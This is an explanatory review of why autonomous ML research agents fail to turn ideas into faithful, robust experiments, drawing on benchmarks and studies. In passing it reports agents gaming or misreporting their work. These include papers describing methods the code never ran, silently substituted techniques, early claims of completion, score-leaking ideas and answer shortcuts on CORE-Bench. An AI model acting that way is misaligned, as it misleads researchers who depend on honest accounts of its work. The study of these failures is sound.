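# Why autonomous research agents struggle to turn ideas into working, reliable experiments

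## What does a research agent do, and what counts as a working implementation?

A research agent is a language model that plans and carries out a study by calling tools, writing code and reading the results, with little or no human help. The best-documented agents work in machine learning, where experiments take place entirely on a computer. The agent can generate or download a dataset, train a small model on it, measure the outcome and write a paper. In a 2025 position paper, researchers argued that these agents are limited by their ability to carry out ideas, not their ability to generate them. Whether the researchers were right depends on what agents do at each stage of a study and on what counts as a working implementation.

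### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness or scaffold, to open files and start training runs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model combined with a harness that supplies the tools, the file system, a way to run code and the control flow. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses for coding.

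*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. Each command makes the prompt longer, but the model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one call. When the conversation passes a certain length, Codex therefore replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

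In this design, the model's only information about its experiment is what comes back into the prompt. A crash returns an error message that the model can act on, but a mistake that prints nothing gives no sign that anything is wrong. The loop also ends when the model writes its closing message, even if it never did the work the message describes.

A study takes many passes through the loop. Fei and colleagues ran eight harness-model pairs on 100 tasks, drawn mostly from recent scientific papers, and the average run took 92.3 steps. A run's trajectory is its full record, including tool calls, code, logs and outputs. Investigators have to read the trajectory to learn what an agent did, because the final report may describe a method the agent never ran.

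### The first end-to-end systems

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented what they called the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery. The system started with a code template that trained a small model. It proposed a change, edited the code through a coding assistant, ran up to five rounds of experiments and wrote a paper, for less than $15 per paper. If a run crashed or timed out, the assistant received the error and could try again up to four times. Even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best papers, only 38 of 51 ideas completed their experiments on one template and 20 of 52 on another.

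The team examined one of the resulting papers closely. Its main numbers matched the logs, but a layer meant to enlarge the network's input effectively did not. The paper also listed graphics processors that the experiment had not used and reported a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), no longer uses templates. The system writes its own code and keeps many versions of an experiment in a branching tree, choosing at each step which to debug and which to refine. It moves from a prototype through tuning to the main experiments, and then to ablations, in which it removes or alters one component at a time to see what that component contributes. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.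 Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

This was a first, but the bar was modest. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the later *Nature* paper on both systems. People also chose three ideas from about forty, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. The experiment therefore showed that the system could produce such a paper, but not how often it would.

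General-purpose coding agents have since overtaken these specialised systems on at least some work. *Mechanist* (2026), a paper about agents for studying the inner workings of AI models, found that Claude Code outperformed the AI Scientist.

### One small study, from idea to paper

The accepted workshop paper is a convenient example because Yamada and colleagues published the original idea, the finished text and their own review of the code.

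Ideation, the choice of a question, hypothesis and method, began from the workshop's theme of negative and unexpected results. The system chose to study compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned from "3+4" and "7\*2" should be able to handle "3\*2". The system hypothesised that an extra penalty during training would strengthen this ability. It planned to test this on SCAN and COGS, two datasets designed to measure compositional generalisation, and then on real tasks such as machine translation.

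The system searched Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, to check that the idea was new and to find references. The results were patchy. For example, it cited a textbook for the LSTM, the type of network it used, where the human team expected the original 1997 paper.

Implementation, which turns an idea into code, data processing and experiments, came out much narrower than the plan. Instead of SCAN and COGS, the program generated short arithmetic expressions, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The LSTM read each expression one symbol at a time, carrying a running memory known as its hidden state, and had to output the answer. In the paper, the training objective is

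L_total = L_main + λ · L_comp, where L_comp = (1/(T−1)) · Σ ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖², summed over t = 1, …, T−1.

Here L_main is the squared error of the answer, h_t is the hidden state after symbol t, T is the number of symbols and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large when the hidden state changes sharply from one symbol to the next. The system's rationale was that smaller changes would favour representations built up from their parts.

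The next stage was analysis, which showed that the network answered about 84% of the test expressions correctly without the penalty. A larger λ shrank the penalty term as intended, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. At the writing stage, the system reported this as a negative result, which suited the workshop. Fei and colleagues' version of this sequence adds a stage in which the agent reviews its own report.

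### Executable, faithful, robust

Did the implementation work? The question can mean at least three different things, and the arithmetic study gives a different answer to each.

Code is executable if it runs to the end and produces the required output. The AI Scientist-v2 checks this automatically. It labels a script "buggy" if the script raises an error, and may later try to repair it using the stored error message. The published code for the arithmetic study passed. However, the paper mentions nested expressions, and the program's character table holds only the ten digits and four operators, so an input such as "(3+4)\*2" would probably have stopped it with an error.

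Code is faithful if it does what the plan or paper describes, and this study's code does not. The formula above penalises changes in the hidden state, but the code applies the penalty to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes them. Training therefore pushed the vectors of neighbouring symbols towards each other and put no direct constraint on the network's memory. The negative result may well hold for that procedure, but it is little evidence about the one in the paper. A workshop reviewer who recommended acceptance repeated the paper's description of the method as a penalty on the hidden state.

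The test data had a similar fault. The paper describes the 200 test expressions as "not seen during training", but the code draws both sets at random from the same small pool. When Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times, they found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The true share is probably higher. The digits 1 to 9 and two operators allow only 162 expressions, and 1,000 random draws would miss any given one about 0.2% of the time, so nearly every test item should have appeared in training. Counting each distinct shared expression once and dividing by 200 gives a figure near 57%. Both faults are silent failures, which are errors that raise no message and leave a plausible but wrong result.

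More recent agents also produce unfaithful code. In one experiment in *Mechanist*, Claude Code was asked to steer a model's behaviour with Recursive Feature Machines but used a different technique, Contrastive Activation Addition. Code with this kind of substitution can run without errors.

A result is robust if it survives a change of random seed, data or reasonable settings. The AI Scientist-v2 repeats its best experiments with new seeds, which tests only the first of these. One variant of the network, an LSTM with an added attention mechanism, scored 100% on the test set. When Yamada and colleagues reran the experiment with the numbers 10 to 19 instead of 1 to 9, this variant's accuracy fell to 56%, and the plain LSTM's fell from 85% to zero. Two-digit numbers make the task harder because the expressions are longer and the answers larger. The original scores are still valid, but only for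 single-digit problems, most of which the network could have memorised.

Some developers already measure the first two standards separately. *AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) scores its system on "completeness", meaning that the agent produces code that runs within its budget, and on "correctness", for which other language models grade how well the code matches the idea on a five-point scale. With Claude models, completeness reached 93.8%. This figure needs some care because the agent itself signals whether it has resolved the case, and it does not show whether the code is correct. A Python interpreter can easily detect a crash, whereas checking faithfulness requires comparing the code with the text, and checking robustness requires more runs.

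### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

How much an agent can learn about its own mistakes also depends on the kind of task. In a verifiable task, a program can score the result against a fixed measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as MLE-Bench, in which agents enter 75 past data-science competitions, and contests to train a small language model as fast as possible. An open-ended task has no fixed measure of success, so the agent must decide what evidence would answer the question. Open-ended work includes choosing which hypotheses to test, recognising that an approach has failed, and starting again.

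On a verifiable task, the agent loop adds a score to the model's prompt after each attempt, so the model can keep changes that raise the score. On an open-ended task, the model sees its outputs but gets no signal of whether they bring it closer to an answer. Fei and colleagues divide their 100 tasks in roughly this way, into 30 with an explicit target and 70 without one.

A task can produce numbers even when no program scores the answer to its research question. The arithmetic study produced a test accuracy at every step, but its question was whether the penalty makes a network more compositional, which no program scored. The system treated a lower penalty term as a sign of compositional structure. The human team called this "a stretch" because nothing in the paper had established that the two were linked.

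A fixed measure is vulnerable to metric gaming, which means raising a score without doing the work the score was meant to measure. Lu and colleagues encountered this in 2024, when a few of the first AI Scientist's ideas for better language models let information about upcoming text leak into the prediction. The leak raised the models' scores without improving the models.

### Two meanings of "execution"

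The claim that agents fail at execution is harder to test than it looks, because researchers use "execution" in two senses. The narrow sense is implementation, which means writing the code, preparing the data and getting the experiments to run. The broader sense is carrying out a whole research plan, which also includes choosing a fair comparison, noticing when a result is too weak to support a conclusion, and changing the plan.

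An agent's experiment can run without producing a meaningful result. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a run in which the system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline, the reference method for the comparison, performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made the comparison meaningless.

The work of Kirgis and colleagues shows most clearly how the narrow and wide senses of execution differ. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, and asked the papers' original authors to review the papers the agents produced. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The claim that agents struggle with execution is therefore true of these two runs only in the wide sense, which includes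 much of the scientific judgement that one might have expected to count as part of the ideas.

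## What evidence first pointed to implementation as the bottleneck?

A position paper published in June 2025 called implementation the "fundamental bottleneck" for research agents. It defined an AI scientist as a system that can form scientific ideas and do the work needed to confirm or refute them. Its evidence was publication and citation counts, scores on five benchmarks, and an AI reviewer's assessment of 28 papers that agents had written.

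They used "implementation" broadly to mean execution, including interpreting results and revising the plan. But much of their evidence concerns only whether agents can write and run code.

### Publications and citations

Researchers gathered the preprints on AI scientists that had appeared by May 23, 2025, and sorted them by whether they included concrete implementation details. Papers without these details were more common but averaged fewer citations, 10.3 compared with 25.0 for papers with them. The researchers inferred that implementation must be hard, since so few papers include it even though it seems to bring more recognition.

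The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. Papers without an implementation had 216 citations in total and papers with one had 325, which implies about 21 papers in the first group and 13 in the second. If one of the 13 had 200 citations, the other twelve would average about 10, the same as the papers without an implementation. Citations also depend on a paper's age and publicity, and on whether other teams can reuse its software.

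A more basic problem is that these counts describe people's work. They may show that building an AI scientist takes researchers more effort than proposing one, but that is little evidence of which part of a study the finished agent does badly.

### Five benchmarks

The benchmark scores are more direct evidence. The position paper relied on five benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

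| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | What the score measures | Score in the position paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 past data-science competitions | Share of competitions with a medal-level result | 16.9% (o1-preview) |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | Weighted share of requirements met | 26.0% (o1) |
| SciReplicate-Bench | Write code for algorithms described in papers (100 tasks) | Share of tasks in which the code passes its tests | 39.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
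| CORE-Bench | Run the code of 90 published papers and answer questions about the output | Share of tasks with every answer correct | 55.6% (GPT-4o) |
| ML-Dev-Bench | Complete 30 machine-learning development tasks | Share of tasks completed | 50.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The researchers contrasted the research scores with results from programming contests, where OpenAI's o3 performed at the 99.8th percentile of human competitors. They called the difference an "implementation gap".

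OpenAI built MLE-bench from 75 data-science competitions hosted on the website Kaggle. *MLEvolve* (2026), a paper on a newer agent, reports that engineers picked them from 586 candidates. Experienced engineers could solve 22 in under two hours, while 15 would take them more than ten hours. The agent receives the problem description and the data, and has 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions. A program then scores the predictions and checks whether they would have earned a medal against the human entrants.

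About 20% of o1-preview's runs ended without a valid submission, which is a failure of execution. But if 16.9% earned a medal, roughly 63% submitted valid entries that were not good enough for one. Code that runs perfectly but trains a mediocre model earns no medal on this benchmark, so the low score reflects both broken code and weak modelling.

SciReplicate-Bench separates understanding from coding more clearly. Agents read descriptions of algorithms in natural-language processing papers and implement them in Python. They scored well on a measure of whether they had followed an algorithm's logic, but the best agent's code passed its tests on only 39% of tasks. On ML-Dev-Bench, which covers everyday development work, every agent scored zero on the tasks that called for improving a model's performance.

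CORE-Bench concerns a narrower skill, computational reproducibility, which means getting a study's results again from its own code and data. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, took their 90 papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers share code in a form that others can run. The papers come from computer science, social science and medicine, and each gives rise to three tasks:

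- On the easy level, the agent receives the output of a finished run and only has to find the answers in it.
- On the medium level, it receives a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for building the software environment, along with instructions for running it.
- On the hard level, it receives the code, the data and a README file, and must install the software and work out the right command itself.

The best agent in the original tests solved 60% of the easy tasks and 21% of the hard ones. The 55.6% in the position paper is a score on medium tasks, where someone has already done much of the setup. The score on the hard tasks would have supported the paper's argument better.

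None of the five benchmarks measures ideation, because people always supply the problem and often the method. Low scores therefore show that agents of that period were poor at implementing ideas, but not that they were worse at implementing them than at coming up with them.

### Writing code and running it

The position paper's most striking numbers come from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asks agents to replicate the results of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, without looking at the original code. The agent has to write all the code, including one script that reproduces everything. PaperBench then copies the submission to a clean machine and runs the script there, which separates real results from numbers the agent typed in by hand.

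To grade the submissions, the team worked with an author of each paper to break the replication down into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 at the lowest level. A language model marks each of these as met or not met. The score of every higher-level requirement is a weighted average of the scores below it:

S_parent = Σ w_i · S_i / Σ w_i

Here S_i is the score of requirement i and w_i is its importance. The score at the top of the tree is the replication score.

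The lowest-level requirements come in three types. Code development requirements check whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation. Execution requirements check whether a particular experiment ran when the team launched the script, and result match requirements check whether the output agrees with the paper's finding.

The position paper contrasted a score of 43.4% for code development with 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for result match. These figures come from different models. The 43.4% is o1's score on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark in which nobody runs the code. The other two are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues also published all three scores for each model, which allows a fairer comparison:

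| | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, with 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| People, best of three attempts (three papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Each model still scores lower on execution than on writing code, so the position paper's point holds after the correction. People who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning also scored lower on execution, but their drop was smaller. Their execution score was 28% of their code score, compared with 10% for o1 and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the drop therefore comes from the test itself, since running every experiment in a paper is harder than writing the code for it.

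The code-development scores may also be too generous. The grader assesses code development by reading the source code, so it can miss bugs that would show up as soon as the code ran. When Starace and colleagues compared the grader with human experts, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.72 for code development and 0.94 for result match.

All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet also frequently ended their runs early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. The scripts they submitted ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the limit was 12 hours. When the team removed the option to stop early and prompted the agents to work one step at a time, o1's replication score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

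More time helped people more than it helped o1. The model was ahead at first, but its score barely moved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. On three papers, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

### Complete experiments

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, covers more stages of a study, with 461 tasks built from 51 papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. A language model compares the design, code and conclusion with the original study, and a separate program checks whether the code runs in a clean environment.

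The top-ranked agent combined OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, with OpenAI's o3-mini. It scored 18.4% for design, 20.3% for implementation and 21.0% for conclusions. It got everything right, with code that ran, in 0.5% of the tasks, or about two of the 420 on which Kon and colleagues checked execution.

This confirms that agents in 2025 could almost never complete an experiment of this kind, but it fits less well with the claim that implementation was their weak point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the same harness, scored higher on implementation (35.0%) than on the other two graded parts, design (16.0%) and conclusions (13.4%). Design here means choosing the variables, constants and procedure for a question someone else has set, so it differs from ideation, but it depends more on scientific judgement than on coding.

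### An AI reviewer's verdict on 28 papers

The position paper's remaining evidence comes from papers written by agents. The researchers used DeepReviewer-14B, a language model for peer review, to review 28 publicly available papers by five systems, including both versions of the AI Scientist. The systems' average ratings ranged from 2.33 to 4.63 out of 10, where 6 is acceptable.

DeepReviewer-14B found "experimental weakness" in all 28 papers, which was taken as evidence that implementation is the bottleneck. However, it also marked 27 papers for unclear or flawed methods, 26 for writing and presentation, and 25 (89.3%) for a lack of novelty, so the same table would support almost as well an argument that agents lack new ideas. A reviewer looking for faults can also criticise the experiments in most papers, so a rate of 100% means little without the rate for papers by people.

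The researchers acknowledged that teams may publish only their systems' better papers. If so, the typical paper is worse than the 28 in the sample, but we can't tell from this whether the ideas or the experiments are to blame.

It is also unclear how far to trust the grades. Three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 received the lowest average, although human reviewers had scored one of that system's papers highly enough for a workshop. The workshop's modest acceptance standard may explain some of the difference. A reviewer that reads only the manuscript also cannot detect code that doesn't match the method described, such as the misapplied penalty in the arithmetic study.

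### MLE-bench in 2026

All these scores come from models that are now well out of date, so they don't show what current models can do. The ML-Dev-Bench and SciReplicate-Bench results, for example, are from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The best score on MLE-bench rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field. In November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported medals in 70.7% of the competitions within the standard 24 hours, which equals the best published result, and in 76.0% with 48 hours. The agent records what seems to be limiting performance and runs experiments to test those suspicions, changing one thing at a time where possible.

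Kaggle competitions are verifiable tasks, and Starace and colleagues consider many of them dated and relatively simple. Even so, the results undercut the position paper's use of this benchmark, because agents can now usually take a modelling problem from raw data to a competitive entry without help.

### Is CORE-Bench solved?

CORE-Bench scores rose even faster. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% on the hard level. A week earlier, Kapoor's team had published a score of 42% for the same model.

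The first cause of the jump was a new harness. The model scored 42% (19 of 45 tasks) in CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's own harness, and 78% (35 of 45) when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code.

The other cause was corrected grading. The automatic grader had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and others based on valid readings of a vague question. One task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The team checked the answers by hand and dropped the impossible task, which brought the score to 95.5%, according to the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The harness accounts for about two thirds of the gain and the grading for the rest.

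That division holds only for Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent (62% compared with 44%), but Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower (42% compared with 51%). Kapoor was unsure why, but suggested that the newer models might be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hinder more capable models.

A re-evaluation makes the harness effect look less certain. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks. In 20 tasks, the agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file already in the repository. The team corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks.

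Scores stayed high on the new version, with the best agent solving all 39 tasks and several others missing only one. The gap between Opus 4.5's scores with CORE-Agent (82.1%) and in Claude Code (89.7%) shrank from 36 points to 8. The tasks had changed and the two runs used different reasoning settings, so it is hard to say how much of the original gap was due to the harness. The choice of harness still matters a great deal for some models. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex.

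Nadgir and colleagues also classified 56 failures. In 18 of them the agent computed or reported the wrong quantity, in 17 it ran out of time, and in 6 it could not install the required software. Agents did best when they found the cause of an error and repaired the original code, which worked 95.2% of the time. When they rewrote the code instead, they succeeded 67.8% of the time.

The benchmark can fairly be called "solved", but it is easier than most real reproduction. Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code they had run themselves in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises the benchmark for this bias towards reproducible work and for including only 28 social-science papers.

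The evidence from outside the benchmark is mixed. Nadgir and colleagues tested 12 agents on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, and the scores ranged from 84% to 100%. In a small trial, five evaluators from their own team also tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers. The team did not limit its choice to papers known to be reproducible, and it deliberately included two that earlier replicators had judged to fall short of a perfect reproduction. Sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with one, and the agent did all the work in 19 of its 25 sessions. But the trial measured speed and had no independent way to check whether the results were correct.

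*PaperRepro* (2026) reports much weaker results for a system that assesses the reproducibility of social-science papers. The system was accurate in 50.9% of 112 cases overall, but in only 33.3% of those at the hardest level. The paper identifies unreliable execution as the main bottleneck in the harder cases, so the problem remained in March 2026.

### Replicating papers from scratch in 2026

Agents on CORE-Bench start with working code. Replicating a study from a paper's text, as in PaperBench, is a better test of implementation, but there is less recent evidence on it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no PaperBench results from after early 2025. Newer benchmarks set similar tasks in other sciences.

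In physics, *PRBench* (2026) found a pattern similar to PaperBench's. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall in March 2026. The agents did well at understanding the methods and following instructions, but most scored below 20% for reproducing the papers' data. None completed a task from start to finish.

The most recent results come from *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the company UniPat AI. Despite the name, it shares no tasks with PaperBench. Its 93 tasks come from electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics, and agents have to use each field's specialist software. In one task, the agent has to model a set of antennas and recover their radiation patterns.

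The agent receives the paper, a description of what to reproduce and a computer with the software already installed. Wu and colleagues then delete the agent's outputs, rerun its code from scratch and grade only the new outputs. A task counts as fully reproduced if the weighted score is above 90%.

GPT-6 Astra in Codex did best of the ten agents tested, fully reproducing 13 of the 93 tasks (14%), with an average score of 59.1%. Seventy-one of the tasks were not fully reproduced by any agent. Average scores by field ranged from 84.3% in computational materials science to 34.1% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces.

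The scores for each stage differ considerably from PaperBench's. The ten agents averaged 62.7% for modelling, which covers the assumptions, inputs and settings, and 61.8% for execution. The average fell to 42.9% for validation, which covers processing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 were full reproductions.

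This suggests that running the code is no longer the main obstacle. The comparison doesn't directly measure progress, because the two benchmarks have different subjects and grading rules, and preinstalled software removes one common cause of failure. The grading also has a weakness, since GPT-5.6 Sol assessed the criteria that called for scientific interpretation and was also one of the ten models tested.

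A low validation score can also result from faulty implementation rather than poor interpretation of results. Wu and colleagues traced some of the failures to wrong parameters or to a physical mechanism that the agent had implemented incorrectly. In such cases the simulation runs but represents the wrong system, and the error only becomes visible when someone compares the output with the paper. These errors are easy to overlook in reports like those of Kirgis and colleagues, who found in their two studies that agents now complete the engineering.

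## Do agents' ideas hold up once someone carries them out?

If implementation is what holds research agents back, their ideas should succeed when competent people carry them out. The position paper's benchmarks could not test this, but a group at Stanford University has. The group first asked experts to rate written ideas, then had researchers carry the ideas out, and in 2026 automated the execution.

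### Ratings on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the ideas of 49 language-processing researchers with those of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. Such projects need little computing power. Each researcher picked one of seven topics, such as factuality or coding, and had ten days to write a proposal with a step-by-step experiment plan. The agent wrote proposals on the same topics. For each topic, it searched the literature, generated 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so by comparing them in pairs.

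A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide whether an agent or a researcher had written it. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The agent's ideas also scored higher for excitement, but that difference was not significant when the team averaged the scores for each idea. The two sets of ideas did not differ significantly in feasibility, expected effectiveness or overall quality. A second set of agent ideas, which one of the researchers had picked by hand, scored slightly higher than the first on every measure.

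There are reasons to be cautious about these ratings. Most of the human writers came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so the agent was not competing with their best work. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues tested how well one half of the reviewers could predict which ideas the other half ranked highest and lowest, and found 56.1% agreement, compared with 50% by chance. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an idea lost few marks for being hard to carry out.

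The reviewers did warn that agent ideas had vague implementation details, unsuitable datasets and missing baselines. One proposal required further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, although the team had told the agent to consider feasibility.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or the agent had written it. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on the agent's. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours each, and submitted their code and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

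| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas, before and after | Agent's ideas, before and after | Extra fall for the agent's ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both kinds of idea really changed by the same amount. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the agent's ideas fell significantly further on all four measures.

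The study shows that the agent's ideas lost their lead over the human ideas, but not that they ended up worse. If each review counts as one data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not for novelty. If each idea counts as one data point, none of the differences is significant. The second test is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent. Neither group did well, since even a 4 on the review form's overall scale meant rejection from a major conference.

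Careless work on the agent's ideas is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers rated how faithfully each project followed its original idea, and the averages were almost equal (6.42 for the agent's ideas and 6.48 for the human ones). Code quality scores were the same for both, at 3.58 out of 5. However, the researchers spent less time on the agent's ideas (94 hours) than on the human ones (113 hours).

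Luck in the first round of reviews may explain part of the fall, because scores that are high or low by chance tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement. The 24 agent ideas started with an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full sets of agent ideas averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas started at 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. If these gaps were due purely to chance, they would account for up to 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference in effectiveness, leaving about a point unexplained.

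The first ratings were also poor predictors of which projects would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was −0.09 for the agent's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones.

### Why promising ideas failed

Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an agent's idea would make a solid paper for any conference if the experiments were successful and thorough. Once there were results, reviewers discussed them for almost every project and also examined the design of the experiments much more closely.

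Some of the agent's plans depended on missing resources. "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" called for a dataset that did not exist. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" named two real datasets, but they lacked the social information the experiment needed. It also proposed that native speakers and cultural experts rate the outputs, which had impressed the first reviewers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer listed this as a weakness. Six of the agent's ideas had human evaluation replaced in this way, and none of the human ideas did. However, leaving out those six barely changed the results, so the substitution explains little of the fall.

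Some plans also had infeasible or missing baselines. "Entropy-Guided Prompt Mutation" proposed a comparison with Monte Carlo dropout, which requires access to a model's internals, but the experiment used models available only through an online service. The plan for "Neuro-Symbolic Vernacular Parsing" left out the obvious comparison of simply asking a language model to do the task.

Other methods ran properly but made almost no difference. "Differential Confidence Mapping" was meant to bring a model's stated confidence closer to how often it is right. The method asks the model which of two related questions it is more confident about, builds a map from many such comparisons, and uses the map to correct the confidence for a new question:

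c_cal = c_raw − exp(−α · d)

Here c_raw is the model's stated confidence, d is the distance from the new question to the nearest point on the map, and α is a setting. With α at 1,100, which gave the best results, the correction is below 0.001 whenever d is more than about 0.006, so the map probably had almost no effect on most questions. The standard method used for comparison fits a simple curve to the raw confidence, and the new method ends with the same step, so the two should give similar results.

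Both methods were 81.4% accurate. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.006 for the new method and 0.004 for the standard one (lower is better). The new method was better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered, but this advantage depended heavily on α. The new method's overall score fell from 5.3 to 2.3.

An idea can also help with one model and do harm with another. "Adaptive Semantic Masking" hides suspicious words in a prompt to stop users from tricking a model into giving harmful answers. It cut successful attacks on Vicuna-7B, a weak model, by 60% to 79% on general harmful prompts. On GPT-4o it raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13%, because the stronger model could guess the hidden words and no longer refused. This would have been hard to foresee from the proposal alone.

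### Ideas carried out automatically

People needed about 100 hours to carry out each idea, so this kind of test takes too much work to run often. Si, Yang and Hashimoto had tried to automate it in 2024, but their agent often skipped or changed steps, so its code ran but didn't test the idea fairly.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026), Si, Yang and colleagues had more success with a system that turns written ideas into experiments. A language model receives an idea and working code, then drafts ten versions of the changes the idea requires. If a draft does not fit the existing code, the model can revise it up to twice. The system then uses graphics processors to run the first version that fits, and returns the score.

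The team used two verifiable tasks. In one, the ideas had to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the other, they had to speed up the training of a small language model.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for 50 of its own ideas, 84% produced a valid result on the mathematics task and 90% on the training task. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, the rates were 42% and 78%. Many of the ideas that failed with GPT-5 were therefore workable, so a failed run is poor evidence against an idea. The completion rates also don't show whether the code faithfully implemented the ideas.

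Most of the ideas that ran did not improve on the original code. Si and colleagues let three models search for ten rounds, using earlier results to propose new ideas. On the mathematics task, the original code reached 48.0% accuracy, while ideas that changed the algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model. On the training task, ideas that changed the algorithm also did worse on average than the original code.

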